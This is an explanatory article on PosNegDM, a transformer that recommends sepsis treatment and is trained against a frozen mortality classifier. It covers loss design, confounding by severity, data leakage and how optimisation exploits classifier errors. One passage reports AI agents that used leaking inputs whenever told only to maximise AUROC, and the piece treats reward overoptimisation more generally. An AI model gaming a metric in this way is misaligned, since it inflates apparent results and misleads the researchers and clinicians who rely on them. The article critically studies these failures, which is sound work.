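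The classifier is frozen so that the next stage can't change it to lower the survival loss. That loss falls whenever the classifier's output rises, and changing the classifier would be the easiest way to raise its output. For example, adding 5 to the constant term in its last layer would raise a patient's predicted chance of survival from 50% to 99.3%, with no change in the forecast or the treatment. The classifier's score would soon carry no information because it would predict survival for everyone.

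A designer could prevent this by letting the survival loss change only the treatment model, while the classifier keeps learning from recorded outcomes. This would help little if the records stayed the same, because the treatment model's forecasts are states that no patient was in, so they have no recorded outcomes. The score of a given state would also change during training, so a rise in predicted survival could come from either model. Freezing the classifier removes that ambiguity but leaves its errors uncorrected while the treatment model trains.

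### The treatment model and its three losses

Tamboli and colleagues call the treatment model DualSight because it predicts both an action and a state. It is a small transformer with the same layout as the Decision Transformer. It has three layers and one attention head, and it represents each item in the sequence with 128 numbers. If the layers have the usual proportions, they contain about 600,000 parameters. The context length is three, so the model uses at most three windows, or 12 hours, of returns, states and actions. Attention combines information across the sequence, with a mask that prevents each item from using later ones. One output layer produces probabilities for the 25 actions, and another forecasts the next state.

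Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L_total = α × L_action + β × L_state + γ × L_survival

The main experiment uses α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 1.

The *action loss* is the cross-entropy between the predicted action and the action the clinicians took. The *state loss* is the mean squared error between the forecast and recorded values across all measurements. The *survival loss* falls as the frozen classifier's predicted survival for the forecast state rises.

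In the first window, the invented 67-year-old patient received 1,200 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. If the model gives that action a probability of 60%, the action loss is again 0.51. If the data are in standard deviations and the model's forecast for the second window is off by 0.5 in every measurement, the state loss is 0.25, or 0.025 after weighting. If the classifier gives the forecast state an 80% chance of survival, one version of the survival loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The total is 0.76. Even with an error of that size in all 48 measurements, the state loss adds far less to the total than the survival loss does.

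The state loss is still essential, because nothing else makes the forecast match real patients. When Tamboli and colleagues set its weight to zero, they could not get usable forecasts, and they report no mortality figures for that setting.

The survival loss applies to every training patient, including those who died. For a patient who deteriorated and died, the state loss pulls the forecast towards the recorded deterioration, while the survival loss pulls it towards a state to which the classifier assigns a low risk of death.

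### Learning from patients who died

The "PosNeg" in the name stands for positive and negative demonstrations, the records of survivors and of patients who died. Tamboli and colleagues write that they minimise the error in predicting clinicians' actions for survivors and maximise it for patients who died, so that the model copies the first and avoids the second. Their formula is

L_action = L_CE(survivors) + η × L_CE(patients who died)

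where L_CE is the cross-entropy and η is a weight. Since training minimises the total, the formula does what the text describes only if η is negative. With a positive η, the model would copy the treatments of patients who died as well. The paper's table of settings lists α, β and γ but not η.

An invented example shows how much depends on η. Suppose 100 patients were in the same state. Clinicians gave 90 of them treatment A, and 80 of those survived. They gave the other 10 treatment B, and 5 survived. If every patient counts equally in the sum, the loss is lowest when each treatment's probability is proportional to its number of survivors plus η times its number of deaths.

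| η | Weight of A | Weight of B | Learned probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 5.9% |
| −0.5 | 75 | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| −1 | 70 | 0 | 0% |

When η is below −1, the weight of B is negative and the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero. If the program averages the loss separately over survivors and patients who died, each death counts about 9.4 times as much as each survivor, because survivors outnumber deaths by that ratio in the training set. Even η = −0.2 would then make the weight of B negative in this example.

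Whether avoiding B is a good idea depends on why half the patients who received it died. Clinicians may have kept B for patients who looked worse in ways that the 48 numbers do not capture, and B may have been the best choice for them.

The model may also make little use of what it learned from deaths when an operator, wanting the patient to live, enters a return of +1. Every record of a death has a return of −1, so the model can learn to avoid the clinicians' choices only when the return is −1.

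### Two versions of the survival loss

Tamboli and colleagues give two versions of the survival loss, which behave very differently. Equation 2 in their paper defines the loss as log(1 − m), averaged over the data, where m is the predicted probability of survival. Algorithm 1, which lists the training steps, uses the cross-entropy between m and 1, which is −log m. Both losses fall as m rises, so both reward the model for forecasts in which the patient appears likely to survive.

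The losses in Equation 2 and Algorithm 1 both fall as the predicted probability of survival rises, but at different rates. The classifier computes the log-odds of survival, z, and converts them to a probability, m = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −m for Equation 2 and −(1 − m) for Algorithm 1. The sizes of these slopes are as follows:

| Predicted survival | Slope, Equation 2 | Slope, Algorithm 1 |
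|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At a predicted survival of 99%, the loss in Algorithm 1 has almost no effect on the model, but the loss in Equation 2 still has nearly its maximum effect. The Equation 2 loss also has no lower limit. It falls by 2.30 when predicted survival rises from 99% to 99.9% and by another 2.30 from 99.9% to 99.99%, although the first increase would save nine patients in 1,000 and the second fewer than one. With Equation 2, patients whose predicted survival is already high would therefore have the most influence on training, and a patient with a predicted survival of 1% would have almost none.

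Both formulas are used in *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell them apart from real data. In these networks, the known problem with log(1 − m) is its weak slope early in training, when the artificial data are still easy to spot, and the usual remedy is −log m. The steep slope of log(1 − m) at high scores is less harmful there because the second network keeps learning, which brings the scores of the artificial data back down. Tamboli and colleagues call their loss adversarial, but their classifier is frozen, so a high score stays high. With Equation 2, only the other losses can stop it from rising further.

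Class balancing also changes the strength of the push. For a patient with a true risk of death of 2%, an accurate classifier would give a slope of 0.02 in Algorithm 1. A fully balanced classifier puts the risk at 16%, so the slope is 0.16, eight times as large. Training would then push strongly to improve forecasts that were already good. In Equation 2, balancing lowers the slope for the same patient only from 0.98 to 0.84.

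### Where the gradient goes

Freezing fixes the classifier's parameters, but the output still depends on the input, so training can calculate how the score would change if the forecast changed. This is what makes a frozen network usable as a teacher. For any parameter θ of the treatment model, the slope of the survival loss is a product of three factors:

∂L_survival/∂θ = (∂L_survival/∂z) × (∂z/∂ŝ) × (∂ŝ/∂θ)

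Here ŝ is the forecast state and z is again the log-odds of survival. The first factor is the slope in the table above, with its minus sign. The second comes from the classifier and has one slope for each measurement in the forecast. The third is how much the forecast changes with the parameter. The full calculation adds up the contributions from all the measurements.

Suppose the classifier gives the invented patient's forecast an 80% chance of survival, and raising the forecast lactate by 1 mmol per litre would lower the log-odds of survival by 0.3. With the loss in Algorithm 1, the first factor is −0.2 and the second factor, for lactate, is −0.3. Their product is 0.06, so the loss rises with the forecast lactate. Training therefore adjusts the model's parameters to lower the forecast lactate.

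In Algorithm 1, the model takes the recorded state and action and predicts the next state and next action together. The classifier then scores the predicted state. The predicted action is not an input to that state, so it cannot affect the score. Training therefore directly makes the forecast more optimistic rather than changing the treatment. In the example, the patient received 1,200 mL of fluid, and training makes the model forecast a lower lactate after the same 1,200 mL.

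The table shows which losses can change which parts of the model if the program follows Algorithm 1.

| Loss | Shared transformer layers | State output layer | Action output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action loss | yes | no | yes |
| State loss | yes | yes | no |
| Survival loss | yes | yes | no |

The survival loss can still alter the recommended treatments because both outputs use the shared layers. A change that makes the forecast more optimistic may also make some actions more likely. The survival loss could improve the recommendations if it leads the shared layers to represent the patient's condition better. But its gradient does not take into account how a change affects treatment, and the action loss penalizes departures from the clinicians' choices for survivors.

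Two of Tamboli and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. When they removed the action loss, the model chose the same action as the clinicians in 4.6% of the survivors' windows, close to the 4% expected from picking one of 25 actions at random. An untrained output layer would agree with the clinicians about that often, although a policy that had discovered unusual treatments could also have low agreement. When they kept the action loss and removed the survival loss, agreement was 94.7%, compared with 94.6% with both losses. So the survival loss did not noticeably move the model away from the clinicians' treatment of survivors, though it may have changed recommendations for the patients who died.

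The text around Equation 2 instead describes the classifier scoring the final state that the model predicts after a series of treatments it chose itself. If each predicted action went into the next forecast, the gradient could run from the score through the forecast to the action, and training could favour treatments that lead to better forecasts. The program would have to pass on all 25 action probabilities or use an approximation. If it passed on only the most likely action, a small change in the parameters would usually leave that action the same, and the gradient would be zero.

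That route would let the classifier's output influence the treatment model's recommendations, but the recommendations would then depend on how accurately the forecast reflects the effects of treatment. A model that had wrongly learned that vasopressors lower lactate would recommend more vasopressors. The README in Tamboli and colleagues' public code repository has instructions for starting the training on a sample dataset, but it doesn't specify the gradient's route, the survival loss, η or the balancing ratio. Algorithm 1 describes the training in more detail, so it is the better guide to what they probably did.

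### The same score as an ordinary reward

The reward in PosNegDM is still the final +1 or −1, which enters the model only through the returns in the input sequence. The classifier's score, which is not strictly a reward, is used in the loss.

In Peng and colleagues' design, by contrast, the learner received the reward from predicted risk only as a number, without access to the predictor's gradients. Suppose the reward is predicted survival and, for patients in a given state, the next recorded state has an average predicted survival of 90% after treatment A and 70% after treatment B. A policy that chooses each treatment half the time has an expected reward of 0.80. Choosing A 60% of the time raises this to 0.82, so training shifts the policy towards A. Differences in severity may still bias the comparison, but the reward does affect which treatment the policy chooses.

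Learning from the score alone requires many records in which similar patients received different treatments. A gradient through the classifier shows how the score changes with each measurement in a single record, which is a large advantage when there are only 1,319 deaths to learn from. The gradient can show that a lower lactate would improve the score, but the state predictor is needed to determine which treatment would lower lactate.

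The classifier also scores different states in the two designs. A reward calculated from records uses states that patients were actually in, while PosNegDM's classifier scores forecasts, which the survival loss changes during training. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024), which presents a related transformer for sepsis, uses a state predictor to evaluate its recommendations and warns that the predictor may carry over biases from its hospital training data. PosNegDM's predictor can inherit those biases too, and the survival loss adds another by moving its forecasts towards whatever the classifier scores as survival.

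## What does a mortality classifier fail to see?

Any error in PosNegDM's frozen classifier affects what the treatment model learns. Researchers usually test a classifier on patients held out from training, but those patients come from the same hospital, where the same clinicians treated them in the same way. If the classifier has learned a pattern that exists only because of how those clinicians work, the pattern also holds in the test set, so the test doesn't reveal the error. Overall accuracy can also hide errors on rare conditions. If 1% of test patients are in a dangerous state and the classifier is wrong about all of them, its accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The 96.7% accuracy of PosNegDM's classifier doesn't rule out either kind of error.

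### Risk after treatment

In the best-known example, researchers in the 1990s trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, it would have sent home patients with asthma who had been surviving because of that care.

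In sepsis, treatment can hide risk. A mean arterial pressure of 68 mmHg is reassuring in a patient who gets no vasopressor but worrying in one who needs a high dose to reach it. A classifier given only the pressure predicts the same risk for both, so it overestimates the first patient's risk and underestimates the second's.

Adding the dose to the inputs helps with this problem but creates another. Clinicians give vasopressors mostly to the sickest patients, so the drug becomes associated with death, which is called *confounding by severity*. In the invented example below, vasopressors save lives among both moderately and severely ill patients.

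| Patients | Vasopressor | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | no | 3,600 | 180 | 5% |
| Moderately ill | yes | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Severely ill | no | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Severely ill | yes | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| All | no | 3,700 | 230 | 6.2% |
| All | yes | 1,300 | 376 | 28.9% |

Overall, patients on vasopressors died more than four times as often as the others. If all we know about a patient is that they are on a vasopressor, their risk of death is 29%, and a classifier that predicts this will do well on held-out patients. The prediction is misleading only when someone uses it to choose a treatment, because withholding the drug would raise the death rate in both groups.

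A classifier with a perfect measure of severity would estimate the true effect of treatment. The usual 48 measurements capture severity only in part, and some of them partly reflect the treatment itself. The SOFA score, for example, assigns more circulation points for higher vasopressor doses, and whether a patient is on a ventilator is also a treatment decision. Confounding by severity probably also caused the error in the SOFA-based policy that Riachi and colleagues discuss.

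### Accurate predictions and worse care

Monitoring a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it may not reveal such a problem, because its predictions may get better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit from it.

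This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to the model's performance as measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model predicts a lower risk of death for a random survivor than for a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
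|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. Conversely, if the hospital had treated nobody and then started treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have saved 20 lives and the AUROC would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would keep the harmful policy and might withdraw the good one.

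Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one. If a treatment never does harm and the new policy gives it only to patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall, regardless of how good the model was. The proof doesn't apply directly to sepsis care, where clinicians already vary the dose from patient to patient. But it shows that good discrimination, before or after a change in treatment, is not evidence that the change helped.

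Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it cannot have changed any outcomes and is therefore useless for decisions. This result applies to predictions made before treatment. A classifier used as a reward scores the states that follow treatment, so it could stay calibrated in each state while the policy saved lives by bringing more patients into healthy ones.

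### Clues from clinicians' decisions

Clinicians often act on a suspected illness before measurements confirm it, and a model can then predict the illness from their actions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this happens in the Epic sepsis model, a warning system widely used in US hospitals. The model predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, not whether they will die, and its inputs include antibiotics.

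Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They therefore calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
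|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so the model did no better in the last row than random selection would have. Excluding only the predictions made after a blood culture order gave an AUROC of 0.53, while excluding only those made after a fluid order gave 0.61. The culture order is the stronger clue because clinicians usually order one when they suspect a serious infection, whereas they give fluids for many reasons.

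Losing these clues explains only part of the fall, because early predictions are also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the Epic model's fall at this step might have happened even if it had never used clues from orders.

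The scoring method may also have exaggerated the contrast. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay, and a longer stay has more chances of a high score. The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for those without, which would raise the AUROC for the whole stay. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so they had few early predictions, which could lower the other two figures.

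A sepsis mortality classifier works with patients whom clinicians are already treating, so nobody can test it on predictions from before treatment, as they could with a warning system. It may still depend on the clinicians' judgment, through ventilator use, the vasopressor points in the SOFA score or the pattern of missing tests. A warning system that repeats what clinicians already suspect is unhelpful, but the dependence is more serious in a reward, because these signals are informative only while clinicians make the decisions. A vasopressor is a bad sign if a doctor started it because the patient was getting worse. If a learned policy starts it for some other reason, it no longer indicates that the patient is getting worse, but a frozen classifier will still treat it as a bad sign.

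### Information from after the decision

Some inputs predict death well because the hospital recorded them after the time of the prediction. Length of stay, for example, is unknown until the patient leaves or dies. A procedure on the sixth day shows that the patient was still alive then, and perhaps what went wrong, but a model that is supposed to predict on the first day should not have that information. This problem is called *leakage*. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks for it by fixing a time for each prediction and allowing the model to use only the values available by then.

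One study predicted in-hospital deaths for 430,731 admissions in MIMIC-IV, making each prediction 24 hours after admission. Adding later laboratory values, length of stay and procedures raised the AUROC by only 0.07, but raised the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) by 0.38. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and the AUPRC averages it over all possible thresholds.

The two measures differ so much because only 2% of the patients died. Out of 10,000 patients, that is 200 deaths and 9,800 survivors. Suppose a model flags 150 of the deaths and 5% of the survivors (490 people). Its precision is then 23%. If leakage cuts the false alarms to 1% of survivors (98 people), precision rises to 60%. The AUROC depends on the percentage of survivors flagged, which has changed by only four percentage points. A researcher who looks only at the AUROC could easily mistake a leaking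 model for a slightly better one.

Leakage can occur even when no person makes a careless choice. Bao and colleagues ran a program that repeatedly adds whichever input most improves the AUROC on validation data. On simulated hospital data with known leaks, it chose every leaking input in all ten runs. AI agents based on GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek Flash also used leaking inputs in ten out of ten runs when their only instruction was to maximise the AUROC. When the instructions said to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither agent used a leaking input in any of ten runs. A held-out test cannot reveal the problem, because the test patients' records also contain the later values.

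Treatment records have a subtler timing problem, because a four-hour window mixes what happened before a decision with what happened after it. Suppose a patient's mean pressure is 50 mmHg for an hour, a nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 70 for the next three hours. The average for the window is 65. If a study pairs this average with that window's treatment, as in the table of the invented 67-year-old patient, it looks as though the clinicians gave the vasopressor at a pressure of 65, when they gave it at 50. Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing the measurements from one window with the treatment in the next, but the treatment decision may then depend on something that happened after the earlier window closed.

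Clinicians also make decisions at irregular times, not every four hours. They may change a dose after ten minutes or leave it alone all night. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a study based on a simulated trial, concludes that models trained on evenly spaced windows may be optimal only for that schedule and adapt poorly to irregular ones. Standard evaluation on past records cannot detect this weakness if researchers divide the records into the same windows.

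A mortality classifier can also miss deaths that occur after the record ends. Sun and Tang gave the reward for survival to patients who were alive at discharge or at the end of the record, which covers at most 80 hours. Of their 18,377 intensive care stays, 5.9% ended in death, compared with 12.9% in the cohort that Raghu's group drew from the same database. The two groups selected patients differently, which may explain part of the gap. But a classifier trained on outcomes that stop at 80 hours would learn to count a patient who dies on the fifth day as a survivor, and a test set with the same cutoff would count that prediction as correct. The large fluid trials, by contrast, counted deaths up to day 90.

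### Dangerous conditions with a low predicted risk

A classifier can also fail to respond when a patient's condition is plainly dangerous. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested this with constructed patients. They trained mortality models on the first 48 hours of 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 13.2% ended in death. They made most of the test cases by taking the records of five survivors with healthy values and moving one or more vital signs into a critical range, leaving the rest unchanged. This gave them 177,507 cases, nearly all with changes to blood pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate or temperature. A model passed a case if its predicted risk was above the alert threshold.

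Overall, the models missed 66% of the cases. The table shows the share of cases that three of the models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network that processes measurements in time order, and the channel-wise version first processes each type of measurement separately.

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
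| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

When all six vital signs were critically high, logistic regression gave every case a lower risk of death than the healthy patient it was derived from. Higher blood pressure usually goes with survival in intensive care, and the model, which adds up weighted measurements, probably extends that trend to pressures at which it no longer holds. The channel-wise LSTM gave a 1% risk to a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but had no motor response. With a partial motor response, which is a better sign, the predicted risk was 58%. Few real patients speak normally without being able to move, so the training data contained little information about the first case.

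Pias and colleagues also made 12 cases in which vital signs got steadily worse over the 48 hours, by changing a healthy record step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error. Doctors confirmed that all 12 cases were high-risk, but the three models detected 44% of them on average.

Doctors reviewed only 18 of the constructed cases, including these 12. For the rest, the researchers inferred the correct answer from published normal ranges, and some of those answers are debatable. A patient whose only problem is a high temperature will usually live, especially in intensive care, so a low predicted risk may be reasonable. A low predicted risk is much harder to defend for a patient with six critical vital signs over two days.

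An ordinary test set would not have uncovered these failures because it contains too few such patients. Pias and colleagues compared each set of cases with the training data using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to shift to match another. The distance was 12.4 for the ordinary test set and 33.4 for the cases with several abnormal vital signs.

Balancing the training data with SMOTE, which PosNegDM's classifier uses in a modified form, did not solve the problem. The LSTM still gave a low risk to patients with a critically high breathing rate, temperature or systolic pressure. This is expected, because SMOTE interpolates between real patients and cannot produce values more extreme than theirs. Transformers responded better but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures.

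Nobody has reported such a test for PosNegDM's classifier, which is a different type of network with more inputs. Unlike these models, it takes only a single four-hour window as input, so its prediction cannot reflect whether a patient is getting better or worse. If all other measurements are equal, a patient whose lactate has fallen from 8 to 4 mmol per litre gets the same predicted risk as one whose lactate has risen from 1 to 4.

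### Patients in another hospital

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks on 40,132 admissions at eight intensive care units in Berlin. The networks had been trained on Boston patients in MIMIC-IV to predict the onset of sepsis within six hours, and they were not retrained for Berlin. Their AUROC fell from 0.84 on held-out Boston patients to 0.67 in Berlin.

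Differences in clinical practice probably account for some of this. The inputs included a marker for each missing measurement, and Do and colleagues note that such markers can reflect a particular hospital's habits. If doctors in Boston order a certain test only when they are worried, its absence is a good sign there. The same marker means something else in a hospital that orders the test for everyone every morning, or hardly ever.

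The definition of sepsis also changed between the two hospitals. The Berlin data had no microbiology results, so the researchers counted an infection as suspected when a patient received antibiotics every day for at least three days. Read literally, this rule excludes patients who died before receiving three days of antibiotics. Some of the model's apparent errors in Berlin may therefore result from the different definition of sepsis.

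Death is easier to define, and models that predict it may transfer better. Bao and colleagues evaluated mortality predictions for 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals. The AUROC was 0.925 for all hospitals combined and 0.866 at the worst one. When they left each hospital out of training in turn and tested the model there, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96, even for patients with diagnosis codes absent from the training data. But these were general hospital admissions with a death rate of 0.52%, and picking out the few dying patients among many who are barely ill is easier than ranking patients who all have sepsis.

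A classifier can have a good AUROC in a new hospital and still predict the wrong probabilities. If the new hospital's patients have twice the odds of death at every level of measured severity, the classifier ranks them just as well as before, but it predicts a 10% risk for patients whose true risk is 18%. A treatment model trained on those probabilities would use the wrong risk for nearly every patient.

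## How can training exploit the classifier's errors?

A held-out test measures a classifier's errors on cases that were not selected for their scores. Training favors treatments and forecasts with high predicted survival, and some of these score well only because the classifier is wrong about them. *Classifier exploitation* means raising predicted survival through such errors, without a matching gain in real survival. Selecting whatever scores best is enough to cause it, even without intent.

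### Why the best score is often an error

Suppose a patient's true risk of death is 10% under each of 25 possible treatments. A model scores each treatment by the predicted risk in the state that follows it, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log-odds. The model is fairly good, since about two thirds of its predictions lie between 6.3% and 15.5%.

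The average error is zero for a treatment picked at random, but picking the treatment with the lowest predicted risk also picks the largest favourable error. The largest of 25 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.97, so the predicted log-odds of death for the chosen treatment are too low by 0.5 × 1.97, or about 0.98, on average. An error of that size lowers the log-odds from −2.20 to −3.18, so the predicted risk is about 4% when the patient's real risk is 10%.

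The error grows slowly as the number of options increases. The lowest predicted mortality is about 6.8% with three options and about 3.1% with 100. Even if we could choose among all 15,625 treatment sequences over three windows, and their errors were independent, it would be about 1.5%.

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

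The effect is weaker when the predictions share error, because an error common to every treatment doesn't affect which one is chosen. All 25 predictions concern the same patient, so they probably share much of their error. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the average error in the chosen treatment's prediction falls to 0.49, and the treatment's predicted risk is about 6.4%.

Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) confirms that the expected disappointment also shrinks as the true values move apart. If two treatments have true risks of 10% and 20%, and their predictions have the same independent errors (standard deviation 0.5 in log-odds), the better treatment gets the lower prediction 87% of the time. On average, the chosen treatment's log-odds are underestimated by 0.15, compared with 0.28 if the true risks were equal.

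How much of an apparent gain is real depends on how large the true differences between treatments are compared with the classifier's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for when the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the real share of the gain is V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. The table applies this formula to 25 treatments with an average risk of about 10% and errors of 0.5.

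| Standard deviation of true effects (log-odds) | Predicted risk of chosen treatment | True risk of chosen treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 5.3% |

At a risk of 10%, a standard deviation of 0.1 is about one percentage point, similar to the differences between strategies in the large fluid trials. Those differences were averages, and the effects on individual patients may vary more. If they don't, nearly all of the apparent gain in this example is error.

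Errors of this kind exaggerate a policy's benefit without making it worse than a random choice. A policy harms patients only if the errors systematically favour the wrong treatment or grow as the policy moves away from the records. In sepsis care, training can exploit the classifier's errors in at least three ways.

### Forecasts that resemble survivors

PosNegDM's training can raise predicted survival by making the state predictor forecast values like those of survivors, whatever treatment the patient received. This can't happen in a design that scores only recorded states, because training can't change the records.

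The process resembles making an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often very slightly, to fool a fixed model. The attacker calculates the gradient, which is how the model's output would change with each input value, then moves every value in the direction that brings the output closer to the one they want. PosNegDM's survival loss uses the same gradient, but it changes the model that produces the classifier's input, so that model learns a shift that works across many patients. Gao and colleagues describe research on adversarial examples as closely related to their own field and cite examples from all kinds of neural networks.

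Small shifts in many measurements can together cause a large change in predicted risk. Suppose that, in a simplified classifier, improving any one of the 48 measurements by one standard deviation raises the log-odds of survival by 0.1. Improving all of them by a quarter of a standard deviation then adds 48 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1.2, and the predicted risk of death falls from 10% to 3.2%. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and typically change the log-odds by only 0.17. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary measurement noise well and still fail when many small errors all raise the predicted odds of survival.

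The state loss penalizes the shift only weakly. If the forecasts were right on average beforehand, the shift adds 0.0625 to the state loss, or 0.006 after PosNegDM's weight of 0.1. The survival loss in Algorithm 1 falls by 0.072, more than ten times as much. In this example, the total loss is lowest when every measurement is forecast about 0.4 standard deviations too healthy and the predicted risk is 1.6%. With the survival loss in Equation 2, the minimum is at 24 standard deviations, which no patient could reach. A real classifier's response would not stay linear that far, but the state loss clearly does little to limit the shift under Equation 2.

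If training follows Algorithm 1, the main harm is overly optimistic forecasts and survival figures based on them. If the model's own actions feed into its forecasts, false forecasts can also lead it to favour the wrong treatments.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes that second case. It defines a state predictor as exploitable if the predictor ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. For finite numbers of states and actions, the paper proves that a sufficiently broad set of policies contains at least one such reversed pair, unless the predictor ranks all policies correctly or rates them all as equal. The set of all policies that give every action some probability is broad enough. A finite list of policies can still contain a reversed pair.

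The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a reversed pair, or that the difference in survival would be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

### Treatments that healthier patients received

A policy can also raise predicted survival by recommending what healthier patients received, because severity affects both treatment and survival. This can happen without a state predictor. Liu and colleagues point out that a learner that groups sicker and healthier patients into one state will pick the lower dose for all of them.

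In the earlier example of 5,000 patients, vasopressors saved lives at both levels of severity. A learner without data on severity could still get a very wrong result if it scored each policy by the average death rate of patients who received the treatment it recommends.

| Policy | Deaths the learner expects | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own choices | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Vasopressor for nobody | 6.2% | 14.0% |
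| Vasopressor for everybody | 28.9% | 11.2% |

A frozen classifier used as a reward can lead the learner to rank "no vasopressor" above giving one even when giving one is better, because the states recorded after "no vasopressor" are mostly those of healthier patients. Rewarding the change in predicted risk, as Peng's group did, removes only the part of this difference in health that the classifier can detect before treatment.

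Adding more patient records reduces random errors, but this error stays the same size as long as clinicians keep treating patients in the same way. A state predictor trained on the same records can learn the same error. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of learned patient simulators, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by describing patients in more detail, including the doses they had received over the previous 12 hours.

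### Normal readings and unmeasured harm

A policy may really improve the signs that the classifier uses as inputs while causing harm that those inputs don't reflect. This doesn't require a state predictor either.

A well-known example from intensive care is the attempt to restore blood pressure in sepsis by blocking the production of nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels. One such drug, L-NAME, did raise blood pressure, but patients also had reduced cardiac output and organ damage, and some died, according to *A new perspective on NO pathway in sepsis and ADMA lowering*. In 2004, a trial compared another, 546C88, with a placebo in 797 patients with septic shock. The investigators stopped it early because 59% of patients on the drug had died by day 28, against 49% on placebo, according to *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock*. Most of the extra deaths were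 from cardiovascular failure, possibly because the vessels narrowed too much. *Vasopressor Therapy* reports that the drug had the expected effect on the vessels. A mortality classifier with blood pressure among its inputs, but not cardiac output, would probably have rated many of these patients as improving.

The 25 actions do not include a choice of drug, but ordinary vasopressors also raise blood pressure by narrowing vessels. The OPTPRESS trial, run at 29 Japanese hospitals, compared mean pressure targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mmHg for up to 72 hours in patients aged 65 or over with septic shock. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality* reports that the higher target did not reduce deaths. A classifier that associates higher pressure with survival could still reward a policy for aiming at 80–85 mmHg.

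A normal blood pressure is a much weaker sign of recovery when a policy has raised a drug dose to produce it. Xu and colleagues describe a related failure, in which policies stall because they earn rewards for stability without making patients better.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers need both the true score and the predicted score to track how exploitation develops. Getting the true score for a sepsis policy would mean treating patients with it, so the clearest measurements come from language models.

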